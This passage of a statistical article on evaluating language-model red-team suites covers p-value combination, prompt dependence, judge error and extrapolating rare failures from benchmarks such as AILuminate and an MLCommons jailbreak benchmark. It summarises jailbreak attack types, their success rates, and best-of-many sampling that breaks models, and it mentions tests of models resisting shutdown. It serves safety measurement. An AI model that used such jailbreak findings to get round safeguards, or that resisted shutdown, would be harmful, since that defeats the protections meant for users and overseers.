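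Zaykin and colleagues also simulated effects in both directions, which would be the closest match to a suite where many prompts fail less than the baseline allows. The TPM had the highest power in most of those comparisons, but the results don't fit the description of the simulation. Stouffer's method adds z-scores, so equal numbers of equally large effects in opposite directions would cancel, and the method would reject 5% of the time. In the table, it rejects 0% of the time with one effect in each direction and 85% of the time with eleven.

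For correlated tests with effects drawn at random between −0.45 and 1.3, Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues found that the RTP with resampling had less power (11% to 17%) than Simes's test (35% to 64%). The RTP on decorrelated p-values had a power of 41% to over 99%. Decorrelation can raise power because it lets the test use differences between correlated scores, which are less noisy than differences between independent ones. Suppose two z-scores have a correlation of 0.9 and expected values of 0 and 1. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the gap of 1 is more than twice the noise, whereas for independent scores it would be less than the noise. Decorrelation would therefore help most when near-identical prompts fail at very different rates.

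The table gives Simes's test 35% power when it combines four tests. If the effects are spread evenly over the stated range, its power cannot exceed about 25%, however the tests are correlated. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Simes's test beats the resampled RTP on correlated data.

Evangelou and colleagues tested a narrower null hypothesis, that the genes in a pathway are no more strongly associated with a trait than the genes outside it. In a prompt suite, the equivalent test would be whether one prompt family is worse than the rest. They divided each gene's p-value rank among all genes by the number of genes, and ran the ARTP on the results. Its average false-alarm rate was just under 5%, and its average power was 84.6%, against 84.0% for Fisher's method. The two methods can still differ widely in particular cases. For one pathway of 19 genes that earlier research had linked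 to body mass index, the ARTP gave a p-value of 0.028 and Fisher's method 0.242, before any correction for the number of pathways.

### The asthma results and the μ-opioid receptor gene

Dependence is again a problem in real genetic data. Zaykin and colleagues took 644 published chromosome 6 results for asthma-related traits from a database of linkage studies, which test whether a stretch of DNA and a trait are inherited together in families. Fifty-five of the p-values were below 0.05, but none was significant after a correction for multiple testing. The database listed many of the others only as "non-significant". The TPM can still be used because it needs only the total number of tests and the p-values below its threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it gave a combined p-value of 0.00005.

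The database probably lacks some unsuccessful studies, so 644 is a lower limit on the number of tests. Zaykin and colleagues calculated that the result would stay significant at the 5% level with up to 904 tests, which allows for 260 unreported unsuccessful ones. A red-teamer could make the same calculation for a report that may have left out prompts with low failure scores.

The combined p-value of 0.00005 comes from the formula for independent tests, but the results concern a single chromosome and related traits. Most of the evidence comes from the number of p-values below 0.05. Without linkage, about 32 would be expected, and the probability of 55 or more is about 0.0001 if the tests are independent. Even an average correlation of 0.005 between the events "this p-value is below 0.05" would double the standard deviation of the count, so the excess would be two standard deviations instead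 of four. The combined p-value could therefore be far too small, and the limit of 904 tests too high.

In a separate example, Zaykin and colleagues did allow for correlation. They simulated a chromosome with 2,610 markers and one disease gene, sampled 750 affected and 750 unaffected people, and combined decorrelated p-values in a sliding window of 11 markers. The disease gene produced a clear peak, while the false peaks stayed below a Bonferroni threshold. They simulated only one data set, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure its error rate.

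Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues reanalysed 11 pain-related variants in the μ-opioid receptor gene. The variants are strongly correlated, with coefficients from −0.82 to 0.99. Without decorrelation, the RTP's p-value rose from 0.019 with k = 2 to 0.194 with all 11 variants. With decorrelation, it stayed between 0.018 and 0.024 for every k. They conclude that combining the variants after decorrelation strengthens the evidence for an association.

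That conclusion depends on the smallest of the 11 p-values, which the paper gives as 0.0007 in the table and 0.007 in the text. Only 0.0007 fits the RTP result for k = 2, since 0.007 would give about 0.10 under independence. But the Bonferroni correction turns 0.0007 into 0.0077, which is lower than every combined p-value with a fixed k, so those combinations weakened the evidence. The adaptive method, searching over all 11 values of k on decorrelated data, gives 0.0065, barely better than Bonferroni.

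The comparison between the two ways of handling correlation is also uncertain. The paper attributes the first set of results to resampling that preserves the correlation, but the independence formula gives almost the same results from the same p-values (0.041 for k = 3 and 0.194 for k = 11). With correlations this strong, one would expect a noticeably larger p-value for k = 11.

### The effective number of tests

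An alternative to simulating correlated tests is to replace L with a smaller "effective" number of independent tests and use an ordinary formula. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, checked this shortcut on the genomes of 2,989 British people from two control groups. They randomly labelled half the people as cases and half as controls, tested 359,491 markers for a difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. Because the labels were random, every result came from the null distribution, while the markers kept the correlation found in real genomes.

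In 5% of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below about 0.00000022. The same would be true of 227,838 independent tests, so the effective number of tests was 63% of the actual number. An established formula that estimates the effective number from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix gave 33,279, which was too low by a factor of almost seven, although geneticists had found the formula useful for detecting population structure. A researcher who used 5% divided by 33,279 as the significance threshold would get a false alarm in about 29% of studies.

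Dudbridge and Gusnanto do not reject the idea of an effective number of tests, n. If such a number exists, the smallest p-value should follow a Beta(1, n) distribution. When they fitted both parameters to the data, the first was 0.97, close enough to 1 for practical use. They regard estimating n directly from the genotypes as an open problem and note that n depends on the significance threshold and the type of analysis.

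This dependence is a serious problem for the RTP, because an effective number that works for the smallest p-value can fail badly for a product. In the suite of 100 families with ten identical copies each, the effective number for the smallest p-value is exactly 100. If a tester enters L = 100 in the RTP formula but keeps k = 10, the 5% cut-off falls to about 40. The actual sum averages 51.9, so the test would give a false alarm in more than 80% of suites.

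Permutation avoids the shortcut. *PRESTO* (Browning, 2008) describes a program that shuffles the case and control labels and stores the most extreme test statistics from each shuffle. These give the null distribution of an RTP for any k up to the number stored. With 449,446 markers, 4,687 people and 1,000 shuffles, storing the top 1,000 statistics took just under an hour on a computer of the time. If the people come from several populations, the program shuffles labels only within each population, so the shuffled data keep the differences between populations. The calculation is therefore feasible for very large datasets, but Browning did not measure the RTP's false-alarm rate.

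Permutation accounts only for the markers that a study includes. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue that the threshold should reflect the whole genome, including markers nobody has measured. They imagine a researcher who tests one randomly chosen marker and gets a p-value of 0.05. A single test needs no correction, but it would be absurd to announce an association, because there was almost no reason to expect one at that marker. They repeated their analysis on smaller random sets of markers, extrapolated to unlimited density and estimated 693,138 effective tests. This corresponds to a per-marker threshold of 0.000000072, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000000063 to 0.000000089.

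A red-team test does not need this extrapolation if its conclusion covers only the prompts in the suite. But the argument applies to a tester who tries one unusual prompt, gets a p-value of 0.05 and concludes that the model has a new weakness.

### Whether to condition on the observed spread

A permutation p-value can have the right false-alarm rate and still mislead about a particular data set. *p-Value Histograms* explains that highly correlated tests will have similar p-values, which form a bump somewhere in the histogram. Each p-value on its own is still uniform over many repetitions, but a single data set may have far too many small p-values or far too few.

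The effect can be large in real data. *A coherent approach for analysis of the Illumina HumanMethylation450 BeadChip* reports an experiment on chemical marks on the DNA of 2,664 people. The researchers randomly assigned case and control labels 1,000 times and calculated an inflation factor each time. This factor is 1 when the typical test statistic has its expected size. Its median was 0.96, but the middle 95% of the values ran from 0.84 to 1.46. Adjusting for sex, age, blood-cell composition and other variables removed the overall tendency towards low values, so part of the dependence came from causes the researchers could model.

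An inflation factor of 1.46 means that the z-scores are spread about 21% too widely, and a factor of 0.84 means that they are spread about 8% too narrowly. Suppose the z-scores had these spreads in a suite of 1,000 prompts with nothing wrong, and k = 10. The RTP's sum, normally about 56, would average about 73 in the wide case and 49 in the narrow one. A permutation test compares the real sum with sums from null data sets of every width. It might reject the null hypothesis at a sum of 75, which is ordinary among wide data sets, but not at 62, which would be very unusual among narrow ones.

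The objection is that analysts can see how spread out their own data are and should compare them only with null data sets of similar spread. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating the null distribution from the observed test statistics. Bickel develops this into a form of conditional inference in *Estimating the null distribution for conditional inference and genome-scale screening*. Conditioning improved the results in simulations, and Bickel offers a score for judging when it is worthwhile.

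In *Comment*, a response to an article by Efron, T. Tony Cai (2008) welcomed the general approach but wrote that "much research is needed" on the choice between a theoretical and an estimated null distribution, and on the effects of correlation. A defender of the ordinary permutation test can also point out that its false-alarm rate over all data sets is still correct. The two sides disagree about which hypothetical repetitions are relevant to the data at hand.

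Conditioning can also reduce power, because real effects widen the spread of the z-scores too. If 200 of 1,000 prompts fail somewhat more than the baseline allows, an analyst who estimates the spread from the data may treat part of that excess as noise. The usual remedy is to estimate the spread from the middle of the distribution, where real effects should be rare. In a red-team suite, the middle may consist of prompts with zero or one failure, in which case its width depends mostly on how many prompts are safer than the baseline.

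If each prompt has enough answers to give a smooth distribution, a tester can combine the two approaches. The program estimates the spread of the z-scores in each data set, real or simulated, divides the scores by that spread, and then computes the RTP. Because every data set goes through the same steps, the permutation p-value stays valid overall, and differences in spread no longer dominate the comparison.

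## What per-prompt scores from red-team suites look like

Geneticists usually test each marker on hundreds or thousands of people, which gives p-values of almost any size. Red-team suites produce much less information per prompt, since many record only one yes-or-no verdict from a judge that is often wrong. The RTP can still work on such data only if the suite samples enough answers to rank the prompts and the judge's false alarms do not fill the top of the ranking.

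### How current suites produce their scores

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers. Its first version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official grading. Each half has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Three contractors wrote the prompts and could include variants of a seed prompt if the variants were not essentially the same. Several language models together label each answer as violating the safety standard or not. The tested model's score is the percentage of its answers that violate the standard, and MLCommons grades the model by comparing this score with a reference model's.

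MLCommons also has a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took 264 seed prompts from AILuminate's practice set, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They gave eight open-weight models each prompt in plain form and again after rewriting it with known attack methods, and report results for 11 of these methods. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. The plain-form rates for individual hazards are all multiples of 1/192, which fits one answer from each of the eight models to each of a hazard's 24 prompts.

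Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool published by Anthropic, uses one language model to invent scenarios that might bring out a given behaviour, such as self-preservation. A second model plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The published results cover three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and report the share scoring 7 or more. Bloom normally invents new scenarios on each run, so a tester who wants to compare individual prompts has to switch it to fixed scenarios.

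There are also red-team suites for agents, which are models that can use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers used this data to build a benchmark, which contains about 4,700 curated attacks according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Attack success on the benchmark is close to 100% for every agent tested, so even an insensitive test would reject the global null hypothesis.

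Earlier suites were smaller. HarmBench, from 2024, has 400 prompts by Kaur's count and reports a yes-or-no success rate.

### How strongly prompts in a family fail together

The jailbreak benchmark applies several attacks to every seed and every attack to many seeds, so each attacked prompt belongs to two families, one for its seed and one for its attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) assembles its attacks from 67 components, so they can belong to more than two. The two-step combination described earlier, first within families and then across them, assumes that each prompt belongs to only one family.

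Few studies measure the resulting dependence. Kaur reviewed nine safety documents from leading developers and found that none reports how the results of different prompts depend on each other. Timm and colleagues do correct for redundant attacks, but they do this to estimate the cost of breaking a model. Kaur also found that prompts in two public benchmarks resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble real user queries. Similar wording is only indirect evidence of dependence, because similar prompts don't necessarily fail together.

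The rates that Maple and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation, the correlation between results from the same family. Attacks based on role-play or templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, attacks that impose a structured format 32.8%, and encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations between 12.0% and 14.9%. If a quarter of the attacked prompts fail at 34% and the rest at 13.5%, which comes close to the overall rate of 18.65%, the type of attack explains about 5% of the variance in the yes-or-no results, giving an intraclass correlation of about 0.05. The same calculation for hazard categories gives about 0.03 for plain prompts and less than 0.005 for attacked ones.

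Even a correlation of 0.05 has a large effect in a big family. If each of the 11 attacks has 264 prompts, the standard correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + 263 × 0.05, or about 14. The 2,904 attacked prompts would then estimate the average success of attacks of this kind only about as precisely as 200 independent prompts. The published rates also pool eight models, so the correlation for a single model could be higher. As explained earlier, a test of whether one model exceeds the baseline on a fixed suite needs no correction for shared weaknesses, only for judge errors that affect a whole family.

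The earlier calculation with copied prompts is probably too pessimistic for families of reworded prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change a request's chance of drawing a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so prompts in the same family can have very different chances of failure. Gupta and colleagues tested ten scenarios in five variants each and found that the variants' scores differed least in families with a very high or very low average. This is partly an effect of the scale, since five scores that average close to 1 or 10 cannot differ much, so it is weaker evidence of dependence than it appears.

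Results are also correlated across models. The Decoder reports that in the agent contest, one attack succeeded 58%, 50% and 45% of the time on three related Gemini models, while only about 3% of all attacks succeeded. This correlation can help a tester who uses the previous release as the baseline, because comparing the two models prompt by prompt removes much of the difficulty that a prompt poses to both.

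Dependence is negligible in some evaluation data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, where people compare answers from two models. Standard errors that allow for any correlation between votes on the same prompt were almost identical to ordinary ones, with a median ratio of 1.000. But prompts rarely recur in Arena, while the jailbreak benchmark deliberately reuses each of its prompts.

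### When most p-values equal 1

The number of answers per prompt limits which p-values can occur. With an allowed failure rate of 1%, the possibilities are:

| Answers per prompt | Prompts with no failures (p = 1) at the baseline | p for one failure | p for two | p for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 | – | – |
| 5 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.096 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
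| 100 | 37% | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

If a suite of 1,000 prompts has nothing wrong and each prompt is answered ten times, about 904 p-values will be 1, 91 will be 0.096 and four will be 0.004 or less. A tester who keeps the ten smallest would take those four and six of the 91 tied at 0.096. Which six the tester picks doesn't affect the product of the p-values, but it makes the list of the ten worst prompts largely arbitrary.

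The uniform formula is badly wrong here. Suppose ten prompts fail twice each and none fails more often. A result at least this extreme would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of suites. But the sum of −ln p is only 54.6, below the average of 55.6 under the formula when nothing is wrong, so the formula gives a combined p-value above 0.5.

With one answer per prompt, the RTP can become useless even with a correct null distribution. Every failure has a p-value of 0.01 and adds 4.6 to the sum, so with k = 10 the sum reaches its maximum of 46.1 at ten failures and stays there even if 40 prompts fail. At a baseline failure rate of 1%, ten or more of 1,000 prompts fail in over half of null draws, so the test could never reject the null. Raising k to 40 would remove this ceiling, but the RTP would then only count failures, as the mean does.

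AILuminate scores single answers, and the jailbreak benchmark appears to use one answer per prompt, so neither provides a useful ranking of individual prompts for the RTP. A tester could still rank groups of prompts, such as the 24 prompts for one hazard under one attack.

Sampling five answers per prompt helps if failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts were flagged, with five answers sampled for each. About half the answers to one of the four showed the problem. Two failures in five would give a p-value of 0.001 and three would give 0.00001, so such a prompt would stand out clearly from one that failed once by chance.

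Even with heavy sampling, most p-values can still be 1 because most prompts may never produce a failure. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of their 313 requests, the model Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to 82% of them. They also describe a way to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. In their tests, 1,000 such samples gave results close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the binomial formula does not give p-values for the weighted estimates because they are not counts.

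Graded scores would also reduce ties, but the suites discard much of the detail in their scores. The jailbreak judge gives each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps with the act. It then reduces both ratings to a yes or no. Bloom's published rates also treat a 7 and a 10 the same.

Eshra and colleagues use graded scores that need no judge. They measure excessive length by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and repetition by

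$$r=1-D_2D_3D_4$$

where D_n is the share of distinct sequences among all runs of n consecutive tokens. An answer with no repeated sequences scores 0. These scores are much finer than failure counts, but they measure wasted computation rather than harmful content. The tester also needs data from an acceptable model to turn them into p-values, since no binomial baseline applies.

### False failures at the top of the ranking

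Suppose a suite has 10,000 prompts with one answer each, five answers are harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers. The judge flags about 50 safe answers along with the five harmful ones. If the tester picks ten of these 55 tied prompts, on average about one will be a real failure. The judge is right more than 99% of the time, but nearly all its errors are among the worst scores.

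Sampling more answers per prompt helps if the judge's errors are random. With ten answers each, only about 11 of the safe prompts would get two or more false flags, and probably none would get three. A prompt that really fails half the time would get about five flags. But if the judge always misreads the safe answers to certain prompts, those prompts will show ten failures out of ten and rank above the prompts that really fail.

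Judges make systematic errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, cites a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. It also cites evidence that attacks that confuse a model can produce meaningless answers, which judges count as successes.

Measured error rates can be far above 0.5%. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 859 answers. The judge missed 16.4% of the violating answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to increase false flags.

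The judge's 37.9% false-positive rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers and 83.6% of violating ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of answers to plain prompts and 18.65% of answers to attacked ones. On plain violent-crime prompts, it flagged three of 192 answers, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 1.6%. The 859 labelled answers used to measure the 37.9% came from 15 seed prompts under ten attacks, and they must have been much harder to judge than most answers in the benchmark. A false-positive rate measured on one set of answers can therefore be badly wrong for another.

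The judge's instructions also affect the scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation across the six models tested came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing.

Judge errors also change the baseline. Suppose every prompt really fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 83.6% of failures and flags 0.5% of safe answers. The measured failure rate is then about 1.33%. In a suite of 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each, the ten worst prompts would show a total of about 52 failures on average, instead of the 44 expected at 1%. In the earlier example, 51 was a one-in-a-hundred result, so a tester who ignored the judge's errors would usually reject a model that meets the limit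 exactly.

AILuminate's highest grade allows at most 0.1% violating answers, or 12 out of 12,000. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers would flag about 60 from a perfectly safe model, too many for that grade. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of error they have seen, but they argue that comparing each model with a reference substantially reduces its effect on grades. Judge error can still change a grade, however. If a model violates the standard 1% of the time and the reference 0.2%, the true ratio is five, which earns the grade "Poor". If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers from both, the measured ratio falls to about 2.1 and the grade improves to "Fair".

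Small validation sets cannot show that a judge's error rate is low enough. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with human scores on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86, with the best agreement at the two ends of the scale. This correlation does not measure the judge's false-positive rate. Even if all 40 transcripts had been safe and the judge had flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 7%. To lower the bound to 0.5%, the judge would have to label about 600 safe answers without an error.

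Re-grading the top results takes much less work than re-grading the whole suite. In the example with 55 flags, a reviewer would read only those 55 answers, and wrongly confirming 5% of the safe ones would leave two or three false failures beside the five real ones. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, three people reviewed runs that the automatic judge had flagged, and the majority decided whether each was a true failure. Such a review measures how many flags are correct but cannot find failures that the judge missed.

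Asking the same judge again is a poor way to catch its mistakes, because a consistent judge would repeat them. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. Human reviewers are imperfect too, but nine reviewers of the jailbreak benchmark agreed well on the final verdict for 40 answers, with a reliability of 0.88.

Judge errors can also affect which prompts enter a suite. To choose seeds, Maple and colleagues ran the practice prompts on 12 models and kept those for which their judge flagged at least two answers. For each hazard, they then took the 75 prompts with the most safe answers, which favours prompts with exactly two flags. If the judge had wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, about 12% of prompts that every model answered safely would have passed the first step. That is about 120 of the 1,000 prompts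 for each hazard, more than enough to fill the 75 places. Two people then selected 24 of the 75 for being clear, harmful and easy to rewrite, which doesn't correct the judge's mistakes about the answers.

Badly chosen prompts can get some of the highest failure scores even if the judge detects compliance perfectly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examined ten prompts on political activity from a published jailbreak study. Only one asked for something that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model will readily answer a harmless prompt, so if the suite counts every answer as a failure, that prompt will have one of the highest scores.

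### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

The clearest mismatched comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement* comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. For its own attack, the study sampled 392 answers per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted the prompt as broken if the best answer succeeded. The established attack got one answer per prompt. A success rate of only 0.56% per answer could produce a best-of-392 rate of 89%, so the figures do not show which attack is stronger.

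Repeatedly sampling answers to unmodified prompts can work about as well as elaborate attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues sampled 50 answers from a Llama 2 model for each of 160 unmodified prompts, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each, the best reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little.

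Sampling settings also change how failures are spread over prompts. When the researchers made the model's word choice more random, the attack success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose. Some prompts that had almost never succeeded now occasionally did, and many others succeeded less often. For example, a 20% average could mean that the model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts, or that it fails a fifth of the time on all 100. The ten worst scores would be far higher in the first case. A test on the worst prompts can therefore give different results for the same model at two settings with the same average.

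The choice of attacks can matter more than the model. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five high-risk areas. For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (6%) were universal, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) assembled with expert guidance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%).

Even with identical prompts and sampling, the judge can create a difference between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

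$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false-positive errors on one model and more false-negative errors on the other.

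Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because studies define success differently. Some studies count any answer that is not an explicit refusal, while others require an answer that achieves the harmful aim. A published success rate is therefore a suitable baseline for the RTP only if the study used the same prompts, definition of success, judge and sampling settings, and reported failures per answer. Running a reference model on the same suite avoids most of these mismatches, but the judge may still make different errors on the two models.

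## Forecasting rare failures from the highest scores

A test on the worst prompts can show that a suite fails more than its baseline allows. Developers also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once the model answers far more prompts than any suite contains. Jones and colleagues estimate this from the ten highest scores in a small evaluation set. Their method is the closest in published work to the rank truncated product in its use of top-ranked prompt scores, but it uses them to extrapolate rather than to test a hypothesis.

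### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

A prompt that fails half the time has a score of 0.37, one that fails 1% of the time has a score of −1.53, and one that fails once in a million answers has a score of −2.63. Any score, however high, converts back to a probability below 1, so extrapolating can't produce an impossible probability.

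Let S(ψ) be the share of all possible prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and other rare extremes, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line in the upper tail:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by least squares from the ten highest scores, taking S to be about i/(m+1) at the i-th highest of m scores. To forecast the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S(Q) equal to 1/n:

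$$\log\frac1n=aQ+b\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The paper prints log n − b in the last step, which does not follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the same method and gives the formula with a plus sign.

Suppose the fitted line puts one prompt in 100 above an elicitation probability of 0.01% and one in 1,000 above 0.1%. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and on the line it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt is therefore 0.56% among 10,000 prompts and 2.1% among 100,000. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 98.6%.

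### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, so they did not have to sample thousands of answers. They made forecasts from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked most of the forecasts on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests from the same pool. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a normal curve fitted to all the scores ψ in the evaluation set (a log-normal fit, because it makes −log p log-normal).

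| Quantity forecast | Mean error of the ten-score line | Mean error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer to n requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means that forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of about 50 on average. But 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method therefore gives mostly usable forecasts and some very bad ones, without error bars to show which are which.

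The ten-score line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates give false reassurance. For the share of requests above a threshold, averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the error, so much of that error comes from which requests happen to be in the set. Developers usually have only one evaluation set, so they can't average this error away.

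A smaller experiment used sampled answers, as a red-team suite would. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst new request would be no worse than the worst one in the evaluation set. The forecast error was much smaller than in the main experiment, partly because failures were more common and the extrapolation was shorter. A request with no observed failures has a score of minus infinity, so it cannot be used to fit the line. For substances where fewer than ten requests had any failures, the researchers sampled 500 answers per request.

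The method also worked on questions with two answers, one of them misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The prompts in this test were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to adapt a model to a task. The method's mean error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined the results of ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate.

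Forecasts could also help a red-teamer with a fixed budget choose which model should write attack prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku can write many prompts for the price of a few from the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues forecast which model would produce the single most effective prompt and were right in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two models' outcomes differed by more than two orders of magnitude.

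In all these experiments, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, and the deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications, but they tested neither. They also warn that the ten highest scores may not lie far enough into the tail to show its shape.

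### Is ten the right number?

Jones and colleagues use the ten highest scores throughout and do not report results for any other number. Their results for different evaluation sizes give only a hint of how the number of scores kept affects accuracy. The mean error for the highest probability fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 requests to 1.3 with 1,000. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of the smaller set but the top 1% of the larger one, so those from the larger set lie further into the tail. However, the larger set also reduces the maximum extrapolation from 900-fold to 90-fold, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

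The same choice arises throughout extreme value statistics. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to make it. Their survey includes the best-known estimator of how quickly a tail falls off, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. It averages how far the k largest of m positive observations lie above the next one, on a logarithmic scale:

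$$H_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\log Y_{(i)}-\log Y_{(k+1)}\right)$$

Here Y₍₁₎ is the largest observation. If Y is 1/(−log p), then log Y is the score ψ, and H_k estimates −1/a, the rate at which the highest score rises with log n. If Y is instead the reciprocal of a p-value, k times H_k is the sum in Sood's conditional test on the k smallest p-values.

In large samples, H_k is approximately normal with a standard error of H_k/√k, which is 32% of the estimate for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100. In the example above, an error of one standard error in the slope would move the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 2.1% to as low as 0.6% or as high as 5%. With k = 100, the range would be 1.3% to 3.1% if the line is straight over the whole top tenth of the scores. If the line is not straight, a larger k makes the forecast more precise but more biased.

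A calculation shows both effects. Suppose a tester has 1,000 scores and wants the score that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds. The tester extends a straight line from the (k+1)-th highest score at the slope given by H_k. The calculation compares an exactly straight tail with the tail of a normal distribution, which falls off faster than any straight line. Both tails have the same average slope in the top 1%, and the errors are in standard deviations of the normal scores.

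| Number kept | Straight tail: typical error | Normal scores: average overestimate | Normal scores: random error | Normal scores: typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 1.43 |

For the straight tail, k = 100 is more than twice as accurate as k = 10, but for normal scores, k = 10 is the best of the three. Keeping ten scores is therefore a cautious choice when the shape of the tail is unknown.

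Neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction suits every sample size. In theory, the estimate approaches the correct value only if k grows without limit while k/m shrinks towards zero. Keeping ten scores leaves the slope uncertain by about a third even in a suite of a million prompts, and keeping 10% of the scores always includes some that are not extreme. Belzile and Davison recommend a shrinking fraction and at least about 20 observations, twice as many as Jones and colleagues use. (Their example of such a rule, keeping the m − m^q largest with q = 0.995, has the opposite effect. It keeps 3.4% of 1,000 observations and 6.7% of a million.)

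Analysts often plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays level. Belzile and Davison call this "notoriously difficult" for Hill's estimator, because the plotted curve wanders much like a random walk. Automated rules also disagree. On 3,311 daily rainfall totals from Padova, one rule kept the 54 largest, or only 20 when the analysts limited the range it could search. Several others chose the lowest threshold available, which kept 663. Belzile and Davison add that analysts often ignore the uncertainty from choosing the threshold. The adaptive rank truncated product accounts for this uncertainty by repeating the choice of k in every null draw, but a forecaster has no null hypothesis from which to generate such draws.

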